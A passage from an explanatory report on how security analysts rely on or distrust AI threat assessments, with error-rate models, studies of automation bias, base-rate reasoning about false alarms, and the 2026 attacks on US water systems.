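- Her managers give her 40 per cent less time because the AI is fast (0.6).

The product is about 0.10. With *a* at 0.65 and *h* at 0.85, the engineer and the AI together find 68 per cent of the hazards, whereas the engineer alone would have found 85 per cent. Other ways of dividing the work do better in Siddique's examples:

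| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| AI drafts, one person reviews | 68% |
| People analyse, AI handles formatting and similar tasks | 84% |
| One person works without AI | 85% (assumed) |
| Three people and AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| One person analyses first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique describes the inputs as illustrative and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The percentages therefore follow from assumptions and are not evidence that AI makes reviewers worse. The largest fall, from 89 to 72 per cent, comes from assuming that an engineer who spends 30 per cent of her effort searching finds only 30 per cent as much. People often find the obvious problems first, so the real loss could be much smaller.

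The comparison also favours the alternatives. The 88 per cent comes from three people, and the same formula gives 84 per cent for one person and the AI working separately. The 90 per cent for having the person go first leaves out time pressure, although Siddique writes that it applies there too. If managers cut her time by the same 40 per cent, the figure falls to 67 per cent of the hazards, about the same as reviewing an AI draft. In the model, having the person go first helps only if she gets enough time to do the work.

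One error leads Siddique to understate how hard AI-first review is to justify under the paper's assumptions. Siddique states that the AI must find at least 74 per cent of hazards for a single reviewer using it to do no worse than she would alone, but the paper's own formula gives about 84 per cent.

Some of the hazard-listing model also applies to threat assessment. Deciding which systems to search and which explanations to consider is much like listing hazards, and an AI model's draft could narrow both choices. The term for shared blind spots is also useful. In the three-person example, 12 per cent of hazards are invisible to everyone, and adding reviewers does not reveal them. Two intelligence reports from the same language model also share blind spots.

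But Siddique's measure counts only the hazards that people and AI find, so false findings do not lower the score. An AI that listed every conceivable hazard would score 100 per cent. The equivalent in a SOC would be treating every alert as an attack. The model fits attribution even less well, because combining everybody's suspects does not improve an investigator's answer. Naming both Sandworm and Static Tundra for the Polish attack would not settle which group was responsible. Engineers may also have days for a hazard analysis, while the analyst in the earlier example has ten minutes for an alert.

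The most useful number to take from another study would be *s*, the share of an analyst's ability that remains after she sees the model's answer. The university study could not estimate it, because nobody knows whether any of the 38 alerts the assistant called benign was a real attack. To measure it, researchers would need to plant attacks that the assistant misses and compare how many of them analysts catch with and without its report.

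## Do security professionals trust AI assessments too much or too little?

Security professionals probably trust AI assessments too much in some cases and too little in others, and the evidence doesn't show which mistake is more common. In one experiment, people disagreed more often with advice on cyber threats when they thought it came from AI. In others, professionals could not tell real threat reports from machine-generated fakes. Two-thirds of the practitioners in a 2026 survey said AI had misdirected them within the past year. But many of the people tested were students, soldiers or members of the public, and no experiment appears to have measured both mistakes in working analysts.

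### Why one error rate isn't enough

An analyst reviewing a model's answers can accept a wrong one or override a right one. A study has to measure both errors to show whether people rely on AI by about the right amount, because an analyst could avoid the first error by rejecting every answer, or the second by accepting every answer.

Let *p* be the probability that the model is right, *a* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, and *o* the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. If rejecting a wrong answer always leads her to the right one, the pair's error rate is:

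E = (1 − p) × a + p × o

Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and the reviewer accepts 60 per cent of its wrong answers and overrides 5 per cent of its right ones. Out of 1,000 alerts, the model gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of those mistakes and accepts the other 60, but she also overrides 45 of the 900 right answers. That leaves 105 mistakes, so her review makes the results slightly worse, raising the error rate from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent.

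If she accepts only 30 per cent of the wrong answers and nothing else changes, the error rate falls to 7.5 per cent. But a warning not to trust the model may also make her doubt its right answers. If she overrides 10 per cent of those, the error rate rises to 12 per cent, and she would have done better without the warning.

| Model is right | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers overridden | Error rate, model alone | Error rate, model and reviewer |
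|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 5% | 10% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 99% | 60% | 5% | 1% | 5.6% |

Review reduces errors only when the mistakes she corrects outnumber the right answers she spoils:

(1 − p) × (1 − a) > p × o

Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time and a reviewer accepts 60 per cent of its mistakes. She can override about 4.4 per cent of its right answers before she does more harm than good. If the model is right 99 per cent of the time, the limit for the same reviewer drops to 0.4 per cent. A level of scepticism that suited an older model can therefore do harm with a better one.

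The formula generously assumes that an analyst who rejects a wrong answer always finds the right one. That is true when she rejects the verdict "harmless", because there is only one alternative, but an analyst who rejects a model's mistaken attribution to Lazarus may go on to blame another innocent group. If she finds the right answer only half the time after rejecting a wrong one, the error rate in the first example rises from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent. The formula also treats a needless investigation and a missed intrusion as equally bad.

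The value of *a* may change when the model does. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An improved model would then make fewer mistakes, but its users would catch a smaller share of them. The 60 per cent in the example is an assumption, but it is plausible for a reliable aid, since the students in Skitka's flight simulator followed about 65 per cent of the wrong instructions they received.

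### The same advice under two labels

*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test using cyber threat reports. In the study, 57 master's students with varying experience of security and machine learning each analysed eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The researchers presented the final recommendation as the work of either a human expert or an AI algorithm. Students tended to disagree with the recommendation when they believed it came from AI.

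However, they did not consider the AI more biased. In an equivalence test, the difference between their bias ratings for the two sources was small enough to ignore. Students perceived more bias when they disagreed with a recommendation, whichever source it was attributed to.

This looks like algorithm aversion, provided the advice was sound. Most of it probably was, because the reports came from a national agency. If so, the label led some students to reject advice they would have taken from a person, which raises *o*. The same distrust could also lower *a*, because a reader who doubts everything labelled "AI" will reject some of its mistakes too. Separating the two effects requires an experiment that varies both whether the advice is right and who gives it.

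Van Gerwen and colleagues think the results may apply to first-line SOC analysts, but they want experiments with experienced professionals before anyone generalises. Distrust may not last, which is one reason for caution. The university analysts described earlier hardly used their assistant at first, but later reused its text in most of their reports. An experiment on people who are new to an AI adviser could miss reliance that develops after early distrust.

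### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

Two related experiments did vary whether the advice was right, though the task was identifying aircraft. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation said to come from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

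People's reliance on AI rose and then fell with their background in it, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

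But changing an answer can be right. The main analysis combined good and bad advice, so the peak shows who relied on AI most, and some of that reliance was justified. A separate result better reflects judgment. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose with AI background, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice themselves, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

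Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimates, adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Both are far below the 65 per cent in the flight simulator. The cadets and the public committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and the AI was wrong about half the time, whereas the flight aid was rarely wrong. A SOC analyst who reads a generally reliable model's assessment before opening the logs is in a position more like that of Skitka's students.

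Kahn and colleagues also report that people rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The paper's own counts cast doubt on this result, which would make algorithm aversion a much bigger problem than automation bias.

The analysis seems to include every easier round with AI advice, although the researchers write that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. That restriction should remove about half of the trials, because there were two possible answers and the advice was right at random. But the 702 participants from the public had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds overall, which gives roughly 1,580 trials before any are removed, and the researchers analysed 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives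 about 519 trials, and the researchers analysed 516. If all these rounds were included, someone who identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice from the AI and kept her answer would count as having rejected good advice.

The aversion figures therefore cannot be used to estimate *o*. The estimates of *a* have a similar but smaller problem, because a participant who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it, so would count as having resisted the AI. The paper also gives two overall rates at which each group changed its answers, 23 and 11.6 per cent for the public and 14 and 6.5 per cent for the cadets.

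Still, cadets seem to have been harder to mislead. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, while it made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a person. How thoroughly an adviser has been tested is a much better reason to trust or distrust its advice than the label, which is what Van Gerwen's students responded to.

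It is less clear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets also scored higher in practice (77 per cent, against 52 per cent for the public) and took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI's mistakes familiar. In the adjusted analysis, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets.

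The test also measured only errors of commission. It included no cases where participants could miss an aircraft because the AI failed to mention it, and such errors of omission may matter more in a SOC.

### When readers don't know that a machine wrote it

Distrusting AI doesn't protect people who don't know that AI was involved. In 2021, Ranade and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write fake cyber threat intelligence. According to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), ten professional threat hunters, who search networks for hidden intruders, accepted most of the fakes and were as likely to judge them true as the authentic material.

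Ten people is a very small sample, but a later study suggests the same thing. Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025), in *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, used TinyLlama, a model small enough to train on a personal computer. Cybersecurity professionals were right about 50 per cent of the time when they tried to tell its reports from real ones, which is no better than guessing if half of the reports were fake.

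The experiments show that professional experience doesn't let people spot false threat intelligence by how it reads. The officers who received the report on the Chinese ship were in a similar position. The experimental results are not evidence of automation bias in the usual sense, because nobody was knowingly taking a machine's advice. An analyst at work could also check a report by looking up the vulnerability it mentions or contacting the company that supposedly discovered the attack.

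Fake reports could also mislead an analyst through her own assistant. If the assistant collects public reports, it may find a fake one and cite it. She would click on the link, find that the report exists and matches the assistant's answer, and reasonably conclude that the answer is well supported.

Software was much better than people at finding the fakes. A detector that Pietrzak and colleagues built was right 98.5 per cent of the time on test data and 88.5 per cent on data unlike its training data. An attacker could probably lower its accuracy by using a different model. Even so, professionals whose algorithm aversion led them to ignore this detector and trust their own reading would have made many more mistakes on these reports.

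### The cost of doing without AI

Refusing sound automated advice can be as dangerous as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when two accidents involving the Patriot missile system killed three people. They attribute the accidents partly to errors in the system's automated identification and partly to a practice of leaving it on automatic settings.

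*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence of what people lose without AI in intelligence analysis. In its experiment, 29 German soldiers received 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, many of them irrelevant. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer a commander's questions and another five to judge how likely various statements were. Fourteen could use an AI tool that answered questions, summarised articles and highlighted names. The other 15 had the same interface with an ordinary keyword search.

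The group with AI scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for the group without. Correct answers were based on the work of seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took nearly four hours on average. The AI group's probability estimates were also about 18 per cent closer to those of the seven analysts. Most of the benefit came on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people the gas had injured. On questions that called for an argument, the AI group had no statistically clear advantage.

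The soldiers with AI gave better answers than those without it but did not express more confidence in their judgments. That is mildly reassuring, since one fear about AI is that it makes people overconfident. But the 30-minute limit may have left everyone feeling that they had missed something.

The 21 questions included two trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the answer was none. The AI search got both wrong because it always found a passage that looked like an answer. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers copied these mistakes. However, the AI group beat the other group on all but one question, so it must have done better on at least one of the trick questions, and some of its members must have rejected the search's answer.

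An analyst who asks a model who was behind an attack could easily make the same mistake, because the question assumes that the evidence identifies someone. A search tool that always finds a passage will supply a name even if the evidence doesn't identify anyone.

The experiment was small and used a single scenario. According to the 2024 preprint by Nitzl and colleagues, the start-up Aleph Alpha developed the tool, and one of the authors works there, but the published paper declares no commercial conflict of interest. The result on factual questions is still believable, because better search should help people find a number in 50 articles. It suggests that a hurried analyst working without AI could miss a lot, so it would be unfair to compare a model whose output is reviewed only with a perfect human analyst.

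### Which kind of expertise helps?

In van Gerwen and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about security agreed with the recommendations more often, but expertise in machine learning made no difference. In the aircraft experiment, people who were better at the task relied on advice less. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25 per cent of the time.

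Both results could come from people judging advice on its content, even though they look contradictory. Someone who knows security can recognize a sound recommendation, and someone who can identify an aircraft has less need for advice about what it is. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed similarly thought that analysts who know less about a subject trust a model's suggestions more.

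Knowledge of AI itself has a less certain effect. It produced the rise and fall in Horowitz and Kahn's results, but did not predict errors in the comparison with the cadets. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* cites research in which experienced threat intelligence professionals rated their familiarity with language models at a median of 2 out of 5. If the rise and fall is real, these analysts may be at a point on the curve where they know enough to use a model every day but too little to recognise where it tends to fail. This is a guess, because the two studies used different scales.

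Whyte's *Learning to trust Skynet* (2023) deals more directly with decisions about cyber attacks. It reports two experiments on the role AI might play in decision-making during a cyber conflict, and its findings also involve technical expertise. Whyte's later study has a more impressive sample of almost 700 professionals, but it concerns reactions to AI-driven threats. A person can be very afraid of AI-driven attacks and still trust her own AI assistant, so the study can't settle whether professionals trust AI advice too much.

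### What surveys can't count

Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* reports on the 2026 survey of 536 IT and security professionals by SANS, a security training organisation. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9 per cent said this had happened more than twenty times. Sixty-three per cent reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats. Even so, 78 per cent were actively using AI in their security strategy, up from half the year before.

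These figures show that being misled is common, but they do not give an error rate. An analyst who asks a model ten questions on each of 220 working days and is misled 21 times would be in the worst-affected 9 per cent, although fewer than 1 in 100 of the answers misled her. A colleague who asks 45 questions in a year and is misled by five of the answers would appear less affected in the survey, despite a higher error rate of 11 per cent.

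Survey respondents can report only the AI mistakes they discovered. A person who says that AI has never misled her may check its answers carefully, may hardly use it, or may have closed an alert about a real intrusion on its advice and not yet found out. A high number of reported mistakes can be a good sign, because a team that starts to check its model's answers properly will find more mistakes than before.

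"Misdirected" could also cover a wide range of harm, from ten minutes wasted on a command that did not work to a week spent investigating the wrong group of attackers.

Practitioners' stated views on trust are more encouraging. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, told Help Net Security that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats or rank vulnerabilities, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack is real. Experiments on models support roughly the same limit. But people do not always act on the limits they describe, and a model may offer a verdict that nobody requested, as GPT-4 did at eSentire.

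The survey's figures on misdirection don't cover good advice that people refused. An analyst who dismisses a correct warning may never connect it with a breach discovered months later. If she overrides a correct verdict of "harmless" and spends half an hour searching the logs without finding anything, she will probably remember it as being careful.

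## How should false alarms be weighed against missed attacks?

A team should respond to an alarm when the expected loss from ignoring it exceeds the expected loss from responding. Real attacks are so rare that most alarms are false even when the detector is good. An alarm therefore often justifies an investigation but seldom a plant shutdown. The same reasoning favours having AI review alerts that nobody would otherwise read, although much of the evidence that AI does this well comes from companies that sell it.

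### Why most alarms from a good detector are false

Suppose a company receives 10,000 alerts in a month, and 10 of them come from real attacks. A model flags 95 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On average, it raises 9.5 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so under 9 per cent of its alarms are real. Because the model classifies about 99 per cent of all alerts correctly, a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even though most of the alarms are false.

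People who overlook how rare attacks are commit what statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied Bayes' theorem to the problem:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(no attack) × P(alarm | no attack)]

He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2 per cent of its alarms are real. The share of attacks caught has much less effect on how many alarms are real. At the lower false alarm rate, catching 70 per cent of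 attacks instead of all of them reduces the share of real alarms only from 66 to 58 per cent.

Test results can therefore mislead a buyer. In the test described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real attacks and wrongly flagged 4 of 50 harmless alerts, so 93 per cent of its alarms were real. If it performed equally well on the company's 10,000 alerts, it would catch all 10 attacks but also raise about 800 false alarms, and only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. The share would fall because half the alerts in the test were attacks, compared with 1 in 1,000 at the company.

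The absence of an alarm is also less informative than it seems. Axelsson calculated that when no alarm sounds, the chance that there is no attack is close to 100 per cent for almost any detector, because attacks are so rare.

### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way. Responding when there is no attack costs C_false, and failing to respond to a real one costs C_miss. A team that responds has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and a team that does nothing has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Responding is cheaper when:

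p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranging gives the rule:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed attack costs 20 times as much as a needless investigation, an alarm is worth investigating when its chance of being real exceeds 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. An alarm with a 9 per cent chance of being real meets that threshold. If a needless plant shutdown costs half as much as a missed attack, the threshold for shutting down is 0.5/1.5, or 33 per cent, and the same alarm falls far short of it.

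What the analyst finds then changes the probability of an attack. A finding ten times as likely during an attack as at other times, perhaps an unknown account writing new settings to a controller, raises it from 9 to 49 per cent. A matching work order might be ten times as likely when nothing is wrong, and would lower it from 9 to about 1 per cent. The table sets the loss from a missed attack at 100 and adds an intermediate response.

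| Response | Cost if needless | Respond above | Alarm alone (9%) | Alarm and suspicious finding (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 5 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Cut remote access and run the plant by hand | 10 | 9% | Toss-up | Yes |
| Shut the plant down | 50 | 33% | No | Yes |

These costs are assumptions, and C_miss is easy to get wrong because it should include only the loss that responding would prevent. If a shutdown costs 50 even when the attack is real, it saves only 50 of the 100 lost in a missed attack, and the threshold rises from 33 to 50 per cent.

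The rule also needs an accurate probability, and a language model's confidence may not be one, as GPT-4o's poor calibration showed. The probability also depends on the base rate. If only 1 in 10,000 alerts came from an attack, the alarm in the example would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being real and would not be worth investigating. If 100 in 10,000 did, the chance would be 49 per cent. A credible warning that attackers are targeting a particular controller can therefore change the right response to an alarm more than a better detector would, but only for plants where attackers can reach that controller.

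*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Acting on every signal is wasteful because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies", which also decide when to respond. Waiting makes sense if more evidence is likely to arrive soon and the attacker can do little damage in the meantime. If the attacker can do a lot of damage, the toss-up in the table is a reason to cut remote access first and investigate afterwards.

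### What a needless shutdown does

When a water company stops its pumps, the taps keep running until the stored water is gone. The tower in the small town of Braham, Minnesota, typically holds about two days' supply, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. A town with less storage or heavier demand has less time. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) notes that once pressure drops, untreated ground water can seep into the pipes. A shutdown prompted by a false alarm could therefore create a health risk.

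Isolation is a milder response, in which the company cuts the controllers' outside connections but keeps the plant running. Staff may then have to read gauges and work pumps by hand. A crew on duty at one site can manage this for a day, but it is much harder for two operators responsible for wells, towers and sewage pumps across a county. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists long periods of manual operation among the effects of the 2026 attacks on water systems. A needless isolation can therefore cause some of the same disruption as an attack, and an attacker who knows that a utility shuts down at the first alarm can force a shutdown just by triggering one.

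A needless shutdown is harder to absorb on a power grid, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment and most grids can store only a little electricity. If an operator needlessly takes a large generator offline, other plants must replace its output at once, and a steam plant can take hours to restart. Stopping a heat and power plant in freezing weather also cuts off people's heating. Isolating a small generator may do much less harm. The Polish wind and solar farms, for example, kept running without contact with the grid operators.

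A manager can estimate most of these consequences before any alarm sounds, because she knows how much water is in the tower, how many people can run the plant by hand and how long a restart takes. The probability of an attack is much harder to estimate.

### The attacks of 2026

Attacks on US water systems made the danger of missed attacks much less hypothetical in 2026. On 7 April, US agencies warned that Iran-affiliated attackers were exploiting operational technology at water and wastewater systems and had disrupted some of it (EPA, 2026). On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Many of the affected devices were programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves.

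In Braham, public works staff noticed that the well supplying the tower was malfunctioning before they received any automated alert. They isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes. IBTimes UK's *Iran-Linked Hackers Hit 36 Minnesota Water Systems* reports that Plymouth disconnected equipment at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations and ran them by hand, and that Maple Plain declared a local emergency. Officials found no evidence that the attacks had contaminated drinking water or interrupted its delivery.

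Some utilities elsewhere fared worse. Attackers changed passwords to lock operators out and disconnected controllers by changing their network addresses. CISA reported boil-water notices, and utilities reported lost pressure and flooding to the FBI. *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, from CBS News, later cited unnamed sources who said the attacks had reached at least a dozen states. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems targeted that month, usually through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem. The count covers all targeted systems, whether or not their operations were disrupted.

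According to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026), many officials and experts suspected Iran of the attacks on local water systems, but as of 19 August the federal government had not formally blamed it, and President Trump had said he did not believe it was involved. Investigators were also considering whether someone had imitated Iranian hackers. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, told reporters that "almost every initial assumption of attribution turns out to be true". That may be true of most, but relying on the initial assumption would have pointed to the wrong country in the Olympic Destroyer case. Braham's staff did not need to know who the attacker was to restart the plant.

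In a separate warning published on 19 August, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA reported that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and programs, and the attackers disguise them as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring targets and preparing for later disruption, but did not describe any plant that the scripts had disrupted. The Minnesota attacks seem to have mainly involved controllers made by Rockwell Automation, not Siemens, so they are not evidence of what AI-written scripts can do.

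NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems*, citing the Wall Street Journal, describes suspected Iranian attacks beyond the water sector, on two tankers bound for Texas and on hundreds of grocery-store refrigerators in Europe. The damage so far gives little reason to panic, though. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that Iranian attacks on industrial facilities had historically been localised and caused minimal damage, but warned that the consequences for vulnerable systems could be devastating (quoted in Report's *US warns of increased Iranian cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*, 2026).

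### The case for relying on AI more

Many teams cannot investigate every alert they receive. In a survey of 250 IT and security professionals for Prophet Security, which sells AI for security operations, organisations said they left an average of 28 per cent of alerts uninvestigated, and 60 per cent of respondents said an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident. IT-Online (2026) also reports that an investigation took about 75 minutes on average. At that pace, 50 alerts a day would occupy about eight analysts full time, and three-quarters of the organisations received more than 50.

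Another vendor, Dropzone AI, found that 55 per cent of alerts go uninvestigated, according to ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. The gap between 28 and 55 per cent suggests that the surveys used different questions or respondents. Both companies profit if buyers think the backlog is large. But a substantial backlog is plausible, and any real attacks among the uninvestigated alerts would be missed.

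In the example of 10,000 alerts, a team that leaves a random 28 per cent unread misses an average of 2.8 of the 10 attacks, even if it makes no mistakes on the rest. A model that misses 40 per cent of attacks, as GPT-4.1 did in the best of its simple set-ups, would find 1.7 of those 2.8. This is a strong reason to use even a mediocre model on the unread alerts, but replacing the team with that model would raise the number of missed attacks from 2.8 to 4. A model would have to catch more than 72 per cent of attacks to miss fewer than this team, and some current models may well do so.

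The real gain is probably smaller, since teams presumably skip the alerts that look least serious. It also depends on analysts continuing to read the other 72 per cent. If they start skipping alerts because the model has called them harmless, the model is replacing part of their review instead of adding to it.

Speed is another argument. The agencies wrote that AI had dramatically reduced the time and expertise attackers need to develop working scripts for industrial controllers. If attackers can adapt a script within hours, a team that waits until Monday to read Sunday's alerts may respond too late. Minnesota detected the campaign on a Sunday, which its chief information security officer said allowed officials to warn other towns. Brett Candon of Dropzone told ITPro that chatbots give analysts limited help because they work only when someone asks them questions. He has a commercial interest,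 but he is right that a chatbot will not flag a strange login at 2:40 a.m. if everyone is asleep.

Small utilities have the most to gain from AI threat assessments. John Watters, the chief executive of iCounter, told SC Media that a typical utility has "one IT person covering everything from email to the PLCs". Without a model's assessment, that person may have none. Help Net Security describes a conservation charity whose only security practitioner replaced an outside monitoring service with an AI platform, which cost about half as much and investigated more deeply.

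The water attacks support this case less than they seem to, because a language model needs logs and many small plants keep few. CISA's main advice, to take controllers off the internet, would also have blocked the usual route of attack without anyone having to judge an alert. A utility that can afford only one measure should choose that one.

A model could be more useful against the disguised Siemens scripts. The agencies advised operators to look for controller changes that match no work order, and a model could do the tedious work of comparing logs with work orders every night. They also recommended watching for connections from unexpected countries. This sensible check would also have flagged the contractor on holiday in Russia, so a person would still need to phone him.

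### How much faster, and faster than what?

In Prophet's survey, 72 per cent of the organisations already using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter, and 18 per cent said by more than half. These are customers' own estimates, and they don't measure accuracy, because a program could cut investigation time by nearly 100 per cent by immediately closing every alert, including those for real attacks.

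Independent evidence is more limited. Neither the experiment with German soldiers nor the study in the university's security operations centre measured whether AI helps a working team find real attacks faster or more accurately.

Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven’t reached* reports findings by Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, and Oliver Rochford, who co-founded Aunoo AI. They drew on more than 30 vendor briefings, practitioners' public comments and interviews with people who run AI tools in security operations centers (SOCs). Chuvakin complained that a claim of "50% faster investigations" could mean almost anything, because buyers do not know the baseline, the conditions or how the vendor measured the time. He would prefer a claim that buyers can test, such as an average of seven minutes to reach a verdict on hijacked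 accounts in Amazon's cloud.

They also found that adoption figures often count features that customers have merely switched on, or firms that say they are "exploring" AI. This may help explain why Gartner, a research company, put adoption of AI agents for SOCs at 1 to 5 per cent in 2025, while a year later 39 per cent of Dropzone's respondents said they had AI in full production. Gartner's figure is also specifically for agents, whereas "AI" can mean a chatbot that tidies reports.

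Merlin Gillespie, the chief technology officer of Cybanetix, called "alert reduction" the measure most likely to hide risk. The model in the first example cuts 10,000 alerts to 109, a reduction of almost 99 per cent. Deleting 9,891 alerts at random would achieve the same reduction but lose nearly all of the attacks. An alert reduction figure is useful only if the vendor also reports how many real attacks were among the discarded alerts.

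A practitioner on Reddit tested a language model on 348 known false alarms and one planted attack. The model was right 71 per cent of the time but missed the attack, so it must have raised about 100 alarms, all of them false. Labelling every alert harmless would have been right 99.7 per cent of the time. Nobody can check an anonymous post, and one planted attack is far too few to estimate how many a model misses. However, a company could repeat the test with 50 planted attacks before it buys anything.

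Chuvakin and Rochford's account of what works fits the thresholds above, though they have commercial interests of their own and their interviewees are not a random sample. Teams mostly use AI to gather context, summarise investigations and draft reports, where a mistake usually does little harm. Chase Theodos, a threat detection engineer they quote, does not trust AI to disable accounts or isolate computers, because it struggles to tell an attack from unusual but legitimate activity. Candon recommends something similar for his own company's product, which collects evidence at any hour but cannot change anything.

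### Should a model err towards false alarms?

The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed mainly feared missed attacks. That seems to favor raising the alarm when a model's assessment is uncertain, and the threshold rule supports doing so up to a point. If a missed attack costs 20 times as much as an investigation, a team should accept up to about 19 additional false alarms for each additional attack it catches.

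The decision should depend on how many attacks the additional alarms reveal. Suppose a change to the model means that it catches 99 per cent of attacks instead of 95, but its false alarm rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent. It now raises 509 alarms instead of 109. The 400 extra alarms reveal only 0.4 of an attack on average, or one for every 1,000 extra investigations. The change is not worthwhile if missing an attack is 20 times as bad as carrying out an investigation, but it breaks even if missing one is 1,000 times as bad, as it might easily be when an attack floods a pumping station. The company should therefore not use a single setting throughout, and the model should raise alarms much more readily about the computers that control the pumps than about a laptop in accounts.

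This calculation assumes that the analyst investigates the 509th alarm as carefully as the first. If she properly examines 90 per cent of 109 alarms, she finds 8.6 attacks on average. To find as many with 509 alarms, she would have to examine at least 86 per cent properly, even though she has almost five times as much to read. If her rate fell to 60 per cent, she would find only 5.9, so setting the model to avoid missed attacks would have led to more of them.

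It is uncertain how quickly people stop paying attention as false alarms increase. Axelsson noted in 2000 that nobody had run experiments on this in computer security. He relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, which suggested that most operators lose faith in a device before half of its alarms are false. Security analysts evidently keep working with higher rates of false alarms than that. Curl's maintainers did too, but they ended their bug bounty when fewer than one report in 20 was valid. In Prophet's survey, 40 per cent of respondents said their organisations had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because they could not investigate the resulting alerts. Disabling a rule stops its false alarms but may lead to errors of omission. Attackers can also exploit alarm fatigue. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during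 working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

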